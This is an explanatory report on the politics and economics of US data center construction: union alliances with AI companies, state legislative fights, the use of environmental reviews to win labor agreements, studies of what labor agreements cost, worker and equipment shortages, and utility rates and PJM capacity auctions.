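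Much of the unions' other work is shrinking, which may help explain why they have fought so hard for a share of under 5%. Spending on factories fell 17% in the year to September, and total construction spending fell 2.7%, while data center spending nearly doubled in the year to October. Data center work is also very concentrated. Obando (2026), in *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October*, reports that about 88% of contractors have no data center under contract and that their prospects were getting worse in the fall. A local in Columbus or northern Virginia could lose half its hours if the state stopped approving data centers, while many locals elsewhere would be barely affected.

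Unions are not guaranteed these jobs. Only about 11% of American construction workers belong to a union. The union share of data center work is probably around a third. That estimate is inferred from the view of the Associated General Contractors of America, a contractors' association, that data centers use about the same mix of labor as other commercial buildings, which are roughly one-third union. The plumbers and pipefitters' union told Levy that it has members on over 90% of data center projects, based on an internal survey. Both figures could be true, because a project would count toward the 90% even if most of its workers were non-union.

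### Alliances with AI companies

Non-union contractors can also build data centers, so the unions want promises from the companies that pay for the projects. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 unions with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. Most of the announcement was about apprenticeships and labor standards, but they also agreed to work together on "policy development" and "project entitlement" (NABTU, 2026). In real estate, entitlement means getting zoning and other permissions for a site.

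OpenAI put $1.5 million into training and recruitment, according to GBCA's *OpenAI partners with building trades to support AI infrastructure growth*. That is small compared with the more than $2.5 billion that NABTU's unions and contractors spend on training each year, and the unions stand to gain far more from being hired. OpenAI needs workers because it wants 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, which it estimates will take about 20% more skilled tradespeople than now exist.

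Other companies followed. In April, Microsoft (2026) and NABTU expanded their partnership and began offering construction workers free AI courses. In August, the investment firm BlackRock (2026) signed a memorandum that will give the unions early notice of planned projects, so they can train enough people in time. Meta announced a training program with NABTU the same month, as public opinion of data centers was worsening, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Sociable*.

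The companies also get political help. NABTU's chief of staff, Mike Monroe, told Bloomberg Law that the unions offer skilled work and a way of engaging the community. Union members are sometimes the only people who speak in favor of a project at a packed council meeting. At a January hearing on an Amazon data center in Hobart, Indiana, the president of an ironworkers' local thanked the council for being "the adults in the room". The unions' presence can also annoy people. In Joliet, Illinois, a resident complained to the council that union members had "bullied a lot of people" on their way into the meeting.

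By October, the electricians' and plumbers' unions had joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a coalition to fight moratoria, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026).

A labor agreement for a specific project can guarantee union members the work there, whereas a partnership with NABTU does not. Unions have negotiated such agreements for the Saline Township campus in Michigan, part of OpenAI's Stargate program, and for Project Blue, a data center near Tucson, Arizona. Labor leaders joined Governor Whitmer at the Saline groundbreaking in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026). Union members got the construction jobs in Saline, but it was the developer's lawsuit that overcame the township's refusal.

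Union support may have mattered more in Arizona. Project Blue faced almost six months of opposition, mainly over a land transfer and water use in a dry region. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, agreed that its general contractor would sign a labor agreement on NABTU's terms, according to Schutte's *MOA between County and Beale Infrastructure Ensures Water, Energy, and Economic Commitments* (2025). Union representatives then spoke at a county hearing with more than seven hours of public comment. One speaker said the jobs would let parents who now travel for work be home at the end of the day, Tucson Spotlight reported in *Project Blue secures Pima County approval in narrow board vote*.

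The county board approved the project 3–2. In *Local 359 helps secure landmark project labor agreement*, the sheet metal workers' union, SMART, called it a win and the first entirely union-built project in Tucson. One changed vote would have reversed the result, so the unions' support may have been decisive, but so may the developer's commitments on water and energy.

### Did unions decide the 2026 state bills?

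By June 2026, state lawmakers had introduced more than 300 bills that year to restrict data centers, and in 11 states they had proposed bans on new construction. Unions opposed many of these bills, which often put them in conflict with Democrats who are usually their allies.

Construction unions had the clearest effect in Colorado. State Senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, sponsored a bill that would have imposed clean energy requirements and other restrictions on data centers. Climate Jobs Colorado, a coalition that includes the AFL-CIO and the Laborers' union, argued that the bill would make Colorado the hardest state to build in. It warned that developers might go to Wyoming instead and burn fossil fuels there. Kipp added tax breaks to win the unions over, but they still opposed the bill, and she withdrew it in May, days before the session ended. "This was never going to get through without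 labor support," she told Plautz. Kipp knew how much support the bill had, so her account is good evidence that the unions could block it. But she has filed it again for 2027, and the coalition says it wants to negotiate.

In Illinois, union opposition was one of several reasons that two proposals on data centers did not pass. Unions opposed a bill that would have made data centers supply their own energy, and it failed. A powerful local of the operating engineers, who run cranes and other heavy equipment, also objected to Governor JB Pritzker's plan to pause tax incentives for new data centers for two years. But the pause was also tied to the state budget and to a dispute over Illinois's strict law on facial scans and other biometric data, which business groups say drives investment away. Lawmakers had not adopted the pause when the session ended on May 31, though they could return to it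 later in the year.

Pennsylvania's unions instead supported a rival to State Senator Katie Muth's bill to regulate data centers. Muth told Levy that she struggled to find fellow Democrats to back her bill because they could choose the union-backed one, which she considered weaker. Union leaders also helped Governor Josh Shapiro write proposed standards that included labor conditions. The unions probably made regulation milder and more useful to their members, but they did not prevent it. Shapiro later signed an executive order that he presented as the strictest guardrails in the country, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*.

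In Virginia, the building trades lobbied to keep the sales tax exemption for data centers. It is hard to credit them with much influence there, because the companies that receive the exemption had far more money at stake and so a stronger reason to lobby for it.

The unions lost the legislative vote in Maine, a state often listed as a union victory. They had supported a Democratic bill to study possible restrictions, but withdrew their support when lawmakers added a temporary ban on new data centers. The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The unions may have influenced her, but she had sided with the electricians before, over the power line from Quebec, so she may not have needed much persuading.

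Unions have also failed to prevent some state restrictions. On May 27, Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, stopped accepting requests for new data center tax exemptions while a legislative committee studied the industry. Dorsey Hager, who leads the Columbus building trades, complained that DeWine had acted "without any input or warning" after earlier vetoing the same idea. Data centers provide about 40% of the work for Hager's members. In July, Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of heavily unionized New York, ordered the state's data center moratorium. Contractors protested, and one building expert said the order "sends a hell of a message" (Thibault, 2026, *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first*).

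By December, five states had suspended approvals of new data centers, Labor Notes reported. Voters were even harder to win over, and in November they passed 45 of 46 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Some unions had threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who opposed the projects, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*. Scores of candidates for Congress and governor still won after promising tougher limits or bans.

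The unions did best in legislatures, where a bill's sponsor needs votes from colleagues who depend on union support. Executive orders and ballot measures don't need those votes. Timing could explain the pattern equally well. The bills in Colorado and Illinois failed in the spring, and public opposition then grew quickly. In University of Pennsylvania polls that Jacobin cited, the share of Americans opposed to a data center in their area rose from 49% in March to 61% in July. The 2027 legislative sessions, starting with Kipp's bill, will help distinguish between the two explanations.

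### The split in the labor movement

The AFL-CIO has about 65 member unions and nearly 15 million workers, most of whom will never build a data center. Some worry about how employers will use the AI that runs inside them. In April 2026, about half a dozen union leaders stood beside Senator Bernie Sanders when he called for a national halt to data center construction. Only two, from National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants, said explicitly that they wanted a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law. Of those two unions, only National Nurses United formally endorsed Sanders's bill.

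Jamie Brown, a co-president of the nurses' union, said hospital executives were using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing levels, override nurses' judgment and watch them at work. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants, said workers needed time to get rules in place. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, also stood with Sanders, but her union asked for safeguards rather than a halt and deferred to the AFL-CIO. One of its affiliates, the American Association of University Professors, endorsed the moratorium.

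The electricians replied in May with a memo that asked their roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban.

The AFL-CIO tried to satisfy both sides at its June convention. In its resolution, the federation demanded that union members build the data centers and that technology companies pay their share of energy and water costs. It also called for guardrails on AI in the workplace, such as disclosure when employers use it in hiring. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, had called the conflict a "false choice", arguing that policy could serve both groups of workers. Nelson thought the resolution fell short. The building trades got most of what they wanted, since the federation accepted "responsible data center growth" and did not ask for a pause. But the resolution did not end the argument. Leaders of the Office and Professional Employees union have also called for limits on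 data centers, and some locals of teachers, hotel staff and home care workers have joined coalitions against them.

Unions had split similarly over the Keystone XL and Dakota Access pipelines. But Vachon thinks data centers are harder for the AFL-CIO than climate change was, because this time "the actual technology is the threat". Unlike the pipelines, AI threatens to replace workers such as nurses and teachers.

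The building trades mainly reply that refusing the work would achieve nothing. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers and pipefitters, said that if his union backed a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built". Don Slaiman of Local 26 argued similarly in *The New York Times* in August that if unions "reflexively say no", the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker.

Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, argues that companies have fewer places to build than Slaiman suggests. They want sites with cheap land and electricity, near fiber-optic lines and technology offices, and local opposition keeps ruling out such sites. That should allow unions and communities to ask for more.

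The unions' claim that data centers will go up whatever unions do is in tension with their claim that companies have reason to court them for political support. Both can be true only if unions can affect whether a particular site or bill succeeds without much affecting how many data centers companies build overall. The evidence from Colorado and Tucson is consistent with that.

Stephen Lerner, an organizer best known for a campaign to unionize janitors, argues that data centers could weaken the building trades. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he writes that 80% of construction workers belonged to unions at the end of World War II. As that share fell, he argues, unions came to rely on project labor agreements, which drew their members to the largest and best-paid projects and left ordinary buildings to non-union firms. He says this happened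 in Washington, D.C., when the Metro was built in the 1970s and 1980s, and that unions could be left with very little when the data center boom ends. The risk is serious for a local that gets half its hours from one kind of building. But Lerner does not show that the unions would have kept the smaller jobs if they had turned down the Metro.

Some members share these doubts. Labor Notes interviewed workers from nine locals that build data centers and heard complaints about job conditions and fears that the projects would raise electricity bills and make their unions hated in the community. Nine locals can't represent the whole country, and the magazine is openly critical of union officers. But two workers asked it not to use their real names because officers don't want members to criticize the projects in public, so there may be more discontent than outsiders can see.

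The backlash will take a while to affect union hiring. Projects that already have approval should keep construction growing for "the next few quarters", the economist Anirban Basu told Peck in December. Still, a few senior building trades officers have begun to compromise, according to Labor Notes. Hager had already suggested terms in Ohio. He said lawmakers should make data centers report their energy and water use, regulate the type of energy they use and require community benefits agreements. Developers would pay to meet these requirements, and his members would still get the work.

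## Do union terms and worker shortages slow construction?

Construction unions usually support big projects because their members need the work, but a union can object to a project until the developer agrees to hire its members. The best-documented example is California Unions for Reliable Energy (CURE), a coalition of unions for electricians, boilermakers, plumbers and pipefitters. From the late 1990s it challenged gas-fired power plants, and later solar farms, under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). This 1970 law requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it and lets outsiders sue if they think the study was inadequate.

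### How CURE used environmental reviews

Developers of large gas and solar thermal plants needed a license from the California Energy Commission. CURE would join the licensing case and send the developer requests for data on water, air pollution and endangered animals. Answering took time that developers often didn't have, because they had already promised the power to utilities and could lose their financing or federal tax breaks if they were delayed.

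While California Unions for Reliable Energy (CURE) objected to a proposed power plant, the state's building trades council, which shared an office and top executive with CURE, would seek a project labor agreement from the developer. If the developer signed, CURE would drop its objections. If the developer refused, CURE could go to court once the state energy commission had approved the plant. CURE joined the licensing case for the Palen solar project in Riverside County in August 2009. In October 2010, after reaching a labor agreement, it announced that its concerns about groundwater, vegetation and wildlife had been resolved.

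The best count comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Labor coalition's tactics on renewable energy projects are criticized*, from early 2011. Since 2000, CURE had taken part in the hearings for all 12 renewable energy projects proposed for the Southern California desert and had filed more than 1,300 data requests. It dropped its objections to the eight projects that got labor agreements. It had lawsuits pending over two projects whose developers had not signed, and it was no longer pursuing its claims against the other two. CURE's head, Robert Balgenorth, put the total at more than 40 contracts in a decade, including those for gas plants.

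Critics call this "greenmail". The California Policy Center, which campaigns against the practice, applies the term to CURE's early gas plant cases in *Did Unions Hasten Demise of California's Solar Thermal Power Plants?* Two unions that were competing with CURE's members for the work were just as harsh. In 2011 the state leader of the Laborers accused CURE of holding jobs "hostage", and the carpenters' leader called its use of environmental issues "shameful". Some of the deals also included payments of up to $400,000 to CURE for a trust that promotes the industry.

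Jeffrey Byron, a state energy commissioner, thought CURE sometimes contributed useful research, but he found it hard to believe in a group that worries about the desert tortoise and then "disappears when a project labor agreement is signed". The commission had earlier looked into whether CURE was using environmental reviews to win labor agreements, but found too little information to decide.

CURE's lawyer replied that building trades workers know their future depends on environmentally sustainable projects. Balgenorth added that the hearings protected construction workers and people living nearby from environmental dangers.

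The best evidence in the unions' favor concerns water use. *The Economic and Environmental Impact of the California Environmental Quality Act* (Philips, 2013) describes how unions, farmers and environmentalists objected to a gas plant in Sutter County that would have pumped 3,000 gallons of groundwater a minute for cooling. The developer switched to air cooling and cut water use to under 140 gallons a minute. California Unions for Reliable Energy (CURE) then raised the issue at another plant, Elk Hills, citing a 1975 state water policy that the California Energy Commission had largely overlooked. CURE lost that case, but in 2003 the commission adopted a policy against cooling power plants with fresh water unless the alternatives were unsound.

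A trust run jointly by construction unions and employers paid for Philips's study, so he had a reason to look for benefits, but one of his comparisons is persuasive. At La Paloma, a plant the commission considered at about the same time as Sutter, no outside party raised the water issue, and the commission let the plant take 6,000 acre-feet of fresh water a year. CURE's objections at Sutter seem to have made a difference, even if CURE would have dropped them for a labor agreement.

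Philips also found that developers cancelled or indefinitely postponed about 20% of planned power plants in California between 2001 and 2011, compared with 60% elsewhere. CURE did not stop California from building power plants, but these figures don't show how many months CURE added to the projects that went ahead, or how many developers never applied.

The tactic doesn't always work. The Laborers, who had complained about CURE, later sued over four solar projects in Imperial County but did not challenge about 20 others, according to Voice of San Diego's *Union Used CEQA Against Solar Projects Too* (2015). They never sued 8minutenergy, a developer that used Laborers for much of its work. Mike Dea, who oversaw the union's lawsuits, admitted it got no labor agreement on the projects it sued over. A judge upheld the county's approval in one case, and the union dropped the other after two months.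 The electricians' union, which had agreements with the same developer, praised the projects. A union coalition also lost a case over the Blythe solar plant, according to *Blythe Solar Energy Project Defeats Labor Union Action* (2012) by Faegre Drinker, the law firm on the winning side.

It is less clear whether unions have made similar bargains over data centers. They have had the chance, because the Energy Commission also reviews the backup generators at larger sites. Since 2011 it has exempted 36 power plants of 50 to 100 megawatts from full licensing, including 17 backup plants for data centers, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *SB 887* (2026).

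In the closest well-documented case, an environmental group, the Center for Biological Diversity, sued the city of Pittsburg, California, in December 2024 over its approval of a data center and two warehouses. A year later the group settled for rooftop solar panels, recycled cooling water and other measures (Center for Biological Diversity, *Agreement Secures Renewable Energy, Recycled Water for California Data Center*, 2025). The owner also agreed to pay $750,000 to a foundation for sustainability projects, according to the Climate Litigation Database. A union could use the same law to seek a project labor agreement, but developers in a hurry often offer one anyway, as Beale Infrastructure did in Tucson.

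### What do labor agreements do to cost and time?

A project labor agreement (PLA) normally rules out strikes and gives contractors access to union hiring halls, which should make worker shortages less likely. It can also raise wages, bring in union rules on crew sizes and discourage non-union firms that might have bid less. Economists have mostly studied public and subsidized buildings, because their costs are on record, and they disagree about the net effect.

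Much of the argument over project labor agreements (PLAs) is about schools in Massachusetts. The Beacon Hill Institute, a free-market research group, estimated in *Project Labor Agreements and the Cost of School Construction in Massachusetts* (2003) that PLAs raised bids by about 14%. *Project Labor Agreements' Effect on School Construction Costs in Massachusetts* (Belman, Ormiston and colleagues, 2010) also found a large gap in simple comparisons, but it vanished after accounting for more of the differences between the schools. The schools with PLAs were so unlike the others that the researchers could not easily separate the effect of the agreements from that of whatever had led officials to use them. Officials tend to choose PLAs for large, complicated projects, which would cost more anyway.

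Los Angeles provided a better test because a $1.2 billion bond measure that voters passed in 2016 to house homeless people required a PLA only for developments with 65 or more homes. *The Effects of Project Labor Agreements on the Production of Affordable Housing* (Ward, 2021), a study for the research organization RAND, estimated that the requirement raised construction costs by 14.5%. Developers also proposed an unusually large number of projects just under 65 homes, which suggests that they expected PLAs to be expensive.

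Research on prevailing wages is also divided. *The Effects of Prevailing Wage Requirements on the Cost of Low-Income Housing* (Dunn, Quigley and Rosenthal, 2005) studied 205 subsidized housing projects in California and estimated that wage rules would add 9–37% to construction costs, depending on the method. *What Does the Research Tell Us about Prevailing Wage Laws?* (Duncan and Ormiston, 2019) reviewed the wider literature and found that most peer-reviewed studies showed no significant effect on costs. The findings probably conflict partly because many of those studies covered schools and highways, where contractors often pay close to union wages already. Wage rules raise pay much more in low-rise housing, which mostly uses cheaper, non-union labor.

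*Democratic Abundance* (Andrias and Hertel-Fernandez, 2026), a report for the pro-labor Roosevelt Institute, argues that unions get too much of the blame for expensive infrastructure. It cites research by Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow, who found that spending per mile of interstate highway rose sharply while construction labor costs stayed fairly steady. State prevailing wage laws explained little of the difference in spending between states. The report also quotes the Biden administration's finding that there was no "definitive and compelling evidence" that project labor agreements raise the cost of federal projects, though a lack of such evidence doesn't prove that they don't.

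Andrias and Hertel-Fernandez concede that public transit is different. Labor makes up 40 to 60% of the cost of transit projects in American cities such as New York, compared with 9 to 30% in similar countries. This is partly because of the number of white-collar supervisors, but also because union rules require large crews. Sweden has stronger unions and high wages, yet its crews are more productive and its work rules more flexible. According to the report, this is because American construction unions expect few future projects, so they try to get as many jobs as possible out of the current one.

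If that is right, unions should be more flexible about data centers while the boom lasts, because another project is usually waiting. They would have less reason to be flexible if members began to expect the boom to end.

A data center company can also afford a labor premium much more easily than a housing charity can. If a PLA raised construction costs in Saline Township by the same percentage Ward found in Los Angeles, it would add about $700 million to the $4.8 billion figure in the township's settlement. That is less than 2% of the $43 billion at which Oracle valued the whole project. A company with that much at stake would probably pay the premium to open a few months earlier.

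The studies above measured cost rather than time, so it is uncertain whether a PLA would save those months. Andrias and Hertel-Fernandez argue that union agreements speed up projects by providing a steady supply of skilled workers and reducing turnover. This is plausible for a data center, which needs hundreds of electricians at once, but it depends on whether the local union has enough members to send.

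### Labor conditions in data center law

States have mostly attached labor conditions to tax breaks, which developers can turn down. By June 2026, 12 states besides New Jersey had wage or labor requirements for tax incentives, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count that Plautz cited.

New Jersey went further on January 20, 2026, when its governor signed a law that "requires payment of prevailing wage for certain data center construction", according to BillTrack50's *S4928*. Plautz described the wage requirement as a condition for tax breaks. But EAS Carpenters, the union that lobbied for the law, says it covers most data center projects, and the bill's summary does not mention tax breaks.

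The difference matters because the state has since closed its main tax credit program for data centers. In August, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a bill to end the $500 million program, News From The States reported. One project will keep the $250 million in credits it had already won. A wage rule that applied only to projects with tax credits would now cover very little.

New Jersey does not seem to require a project labor agreement (PLA) for every data center. The state economic development agency's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* refers to wage "requirements" but only to "opportunities" for PLAs. Governor Sherrill's administration has sent towns guidance on negotiating with developers, partly to help them secure PLAs on the biggest projects.

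Standards that Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro proposed in May would require developers to pay the prevailing wage, submit a plan for training workers and create at least 200 construction jobs. A large AI campus would easily meet the jobs requirement, since Saline's developer promises 2,500.

Legislators often drop labor conditions before a bill passes. According to MultiState, a Maryland data center bill originally included a requirement to hire local workers as far as possible, but legislators removed it before the bill became law. A California bill that would have required a "skilled and trained workforce" on data centers stalled in a Senate committee.

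A California law offers data center developers faster handling of lawsuits in return for labor standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 887, on September 21, 2026, according to LAist's *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026). It stops private data centers from using the standard exemptions from review under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). But if a project meets a long list of conditions, the governor can certify it, and judges must then try to resolve any CEQA lawsuit, including appeals, within 270 days. Ordinary lawsuits can take several years, according to Manatt's *SB 887 Would Curb CEQA Exemptions for Data Centers*, a law firm's analysis of the bill.

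To qualify, a developer must pay prevailing wages, use a PLA, sign a community benefits agreement and pay for its grid connection in advance. Within five years of opening, the site must run entirely on zero-carbon electricity in every hour. The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 887* (2026), also requires enough batteries or other storage to cover the site's peak demand for four hours. A 1-gigawatt campus would need 4 gigawatt-hours.

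Manatt thought the labor terms would probably be easier to meet than the energy terms. The Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy doubted that many companies would apply, since they can afford to go through the normal process. The state's electrical workers supported the bill, and a contractors' association opposed it. If few developers apply, the electricians will have gained little from the PLA requirement. Developers that do apply will have to sign a union agreement to get a faster court case, so nobody will have to file hundreds of data requests to secure that agreement.

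### Are there enough workers?

Most estimates of the worker shortage come from groups with an interest in the answer. Associated Builders and Contractors, which represents mainly non-union firms, estimated in January 2026 that construction companies would need to attract 349,000 more workers that year. It uses a model that converts expected construction spending into jobs, but total spending then fell. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its American building plans over five years would need the equivalent of about 20% of the existing skilled trades workforce. That figure also helps OpenAI argue for public training money.

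The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, which has no stake in the question, projected in 2025 that there would be about 81,000 job openings a year for electricians and about 44,000 for plumbers and pipefitters over the following decade. These figures do not measure a shortage, because many of the openings come from people retiring or changing occupations, and employers fill most of them.

Pay is a better test of a shortage, because employers who can't find workers usually have to offer more. The bureau's figures show that median annual pay for electricians rose from $61,590 in May 2023 to $62,350 in May 2024, or about 1.2%, which was less than inflation. The comparison is rough and predates most of the largest AI campuses, but it suggests that the country as a whole was not desperately short of electricians when the boom began. A national median can still hide a severe shortage around Columbus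 or in northern Virginia, where several campuses may need the same few thousand people at once.

In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, 92% of firms said they had trouble filling jobs, and 45% said a lack of workers, their own or their subcontractors', had delayed projects. The survey covered all kinds of construction, and contractors may prefer to blame a labor shortage rather than their own planning.

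Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Oracle had pushed back some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle denied any delay at the sites it needed to meet its contract. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show how much of the delay came from labor.

An apprenticeship for an electrician or pipefitter usually lasts four or five years, so someone who starts in December 2026 will finish around 2031. But apprentices earn wages and do useful work under supervision from the beginning. Contractors can also bring in experienced workers much sooner by paying for overtime, travel and lodging, and union members often travel to jobs in areas covered by other locals. Some workers should be available to attract, because factory construction is shrinking and most contractors have no data center work.

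Equipment is harder to get quickly. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, nearly two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, expected to end that year with about 80 gigawatts of turbine orders and reservations. It planned to produce around 20 gigawatts a year, so a new customer could wait about four years. Connecting to the grid can take even longer. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that the largest data centers might wait up to seven years.

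By comparison, workers in Saline were on site by April 2026, and the developer plans to open the campus in 2027. Power therefore probably limits most large campuses more than labor does, and union terms matter less than either. A developer can agree on a PLA while it waits for a transformer, but it can do little to speed up the transformer's delivery.

Labor and power constraints also affect each other. Utilities need electricians and line workers to build the substations and power lines that data centers are waiting for. A developer that builds its own gas plant to avoid waiting for the grid needs more pipefitters and boilermakers, often in the same county and year as the data center.

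## Why do utilities want data centers, and who pays for the grid?

An investor-owned utility makes its profit on the substations, power lines and power plants that data centers are waiting for. State regulators usually let it charge customers for fuel and wages only at cost. It earns a profit only on its rate base, the money it has invested in equipment and not yet recovered from customers. American electricity use barely grew between about 2005 and 2020, so utilities had trouble justifying new power plants except to replace old ones. A data center that needs as much power as a city gives them a strong case for building additional plants.

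### How a utility earns money

Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion power plant, half with shareholders' money and half with borrowed money. If the state commission allows a 10% return on the shareholders' half, customers pay $50 million in profit in the first year. They also pay the interest on the loan, which is $25 million at 5%, and depreciation, which repays the original cost at $25 million a year if the plant lasts 40 years. The total is $100 million in the first year, before taxes, fuel and staff. The annual charge shrinks as customers pay off the plant, but over 40 years it adds up to about $2.5 billion.

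If the utility built the plant for a data center that never opens, its other customers usually have to pay for the plant. A utility with a million other customers would have to collect about $100 from each in the first year, minus what it earns from selling the surplus power. The commission can make shareholders absorb some of the loss, as New York's did with the Shoreham nuclear plant, but usually only if it finds that managers acted imprudently.

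*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) argued that this kind of regulation gives companies a reason to use too much capital. If shareholders would accept an 8% return and the commission allows 10%, every extra $100 of their money that the company invests earns them $2 a year more than they needed. In the paper's model, a company chooses the mix of capital and labor that maximizes its profit, under a ceiling on profit per dollar of capital. When the ceiling is above the true cost of capital, the company acts as if capital were cheaper than it is, so its total costs are higher than necessary.

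A utility with a large new customer can build a gas plant for it, or pay the customer to use less power during the few hours a year when the grid is short of power. Only the plant adds to the rate base. Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) estimated that the existing American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back at such times, giving up 0.25% of their electricity each year.

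Critics replied that real commissions don't work like the model. The economist Paul Joskow pointed out in 1974 that commissions review rates only every few years, and a utility keeps whatever it saves between reviews, which gives it a reason to cut costs. Early statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether power companies used too much capital. The more recent *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, by Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis, found that raising the allowed return on shareholders' money by one percentage point increases new investment by about 5%. The bias toward capital is therefore probably real but modest. Utilities would want data centers even without it, because a fair return on a much larger rate base is a much larger profit.

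### Why utilities disagree with each other

DTE in Michigan and Georgia Power own both power plants and wires, so they can profit from both when a data center arrives. In Ohio, Pennsylvania and several other states, legislatures separated the two businesses around the late 1990s. A utility like AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus, owns only wires. It earns a return on new lines and substations but charges customers for electricity without adding a profit. When the price of electricity rises, the increase appears on the utility's bill, but the money goes to companies such as Constellation and Vistra that own power plants and sell at market prices.

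Companies with these interests clashed in 2024 over a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Talen Energy, the plant's main owner, was selling power directly to an Amazon data center next door and wanted to sell more. Exelon and AEP, which own wires in the region, protested to FERC, the federal regulator. They argued that the data center would still depend on the grid without paying for it, which could cost other customers up to $140 million a year. FERC rejected the expansion that November. Some wires companies, including Exelon, have asked states to let them own power plants again.

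Cooperatives have no outside shareholders, so nobody profits from a larger rate base. Their members gain if a data center helps pay for existing lines, and lose if it leaves them with debts for new ones. That risk can be very large because one campus may use more electricity than all the other members combined. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia set up a separate affiliate to buy power for data centers on the market and keep the cost off its other members' bills.

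City-owned utilities face the same risk, but the city also gets revenue. In Santa Clara, California, data centers use about 60% of the electricity the city's utility sells, and residents pay far less than customers of the investor-owned utility in the surrounding area. The city has also had to raise rates, partly to pay for new transmission equipment.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

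Most of the cost of a grid stays the same however much electricity people use. Suppose a utility has to collect $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, for an average of 10 cents each. A data center then buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $50 million to the utility's annual costs, the average falls to about 9.5 cents. If it adds $200 million, because the utility needs a new plant, the average rises to 10.9 cents. Other customers benefit if the data center pays more than it adds to costs. Whether it does depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and on the terms of the data center's contract.

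The best evidence that growth in electricity use lowers prices comes from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025). Across states between 2019 and 2024, a 10% increase in electricity use was associated with prices about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower than they would otherwise have been. This is a correlation between state averages, and some of it may run the other way, because companies that use a lot of power look for states where it is cheap. Most of the period also came before the largest AI campuses, when many grids still had spare capacity. The researchers warned that the pattern might not last.

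Virginia has had more data centers for longer than anywhere else. In 2024, the state legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that data centers were paying their share of costs under existing rates. They also projected that the new power plants and lines needed for further growth could add $14 to $37 a month, after adjusting for inflation, to a typical Dominion Energy household's bill by 2040. Both findings can be right because the early data centers used up spare capacity and later ones need new equipment.

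*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a paper from Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that utilities can shift data center costs onto other customers. It reviews nearly 50 regulatory cases about data centers' rates. Utilities often negotiate a special contract with one company, keep the price confidential and ask regulators to approve it quickly. Outsiders then can't check whether the price covers the cost, and a utility eager to win the customer has a reason to set it low.

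Other customers can also end up paying for data centers through the cost of transmission lines. FERC approves the formulas that divide the cost of regional lines among utilities, and each state then divides its utilities' share between households and businesses, often by rules that predate data centers. In 2023 PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., approved about $5 billion of new lines, largely because of data centers in and around northern Virginia. Customers in other states are paying for some of those lines.

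Martin and Peskoe show convincingly that costs can shift, but they don't estimate the total amount shifted, which would be very hard to do because the contracts are confidential. Their argument is weaker for contracts like DTE's in Saline Township, where regulators made the utility responsible for any costs the data center fails to cover. Even there, outsiders had no hearing in which to test the numbers.

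### The PJM auctions

A data center can pay for every wire and transformer it uses and still raise its neighbors' bills by making electricity scarcer. The clearest example is PJM's capacity market. In an annual auction, PJM pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year, and customers cover the cost. Every plant gets the same price, so when new demand raises that price, customers also pay more for the capacity they already needed.

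| Year of supply | Auction results | Price per megawatt-day in most of PJM |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | February 2023 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 |

A household that uses 2 kilowatts when demand on the system peaks would pay about $1.75 a month for capacity at the first price and about $19.50 at the last. The last three auctions all hit a price cap that FERC approved, and their prices would have been higher without it, according to OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*.

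Data centers account for much of the increase. PJM's forecast of peak demand grew by about 5,250 megawatts between the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 of those, according to PJM (2025). Joseph Bowring, who heads the market's independent monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion total to data centers. He attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total for the last four auctions to them, BTW Media reported.

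Bowring's figures probably overstate what data centers cost everyone else. Data centers pay part of the charges, and without their demand, lower prices would have led some old plants to close, which would have pushed prices back up. Before the July 2024 auction, PJM also changed how it counts power plants' reliability, which made supply look tighter. And the $16.4 billion is more than customers pay at the auction price, Power Magazine explains, because some utilities supply themselves from their own plants or have separate contracts. But even half of Bowring's estimate would be nearly $15 billion over four years.

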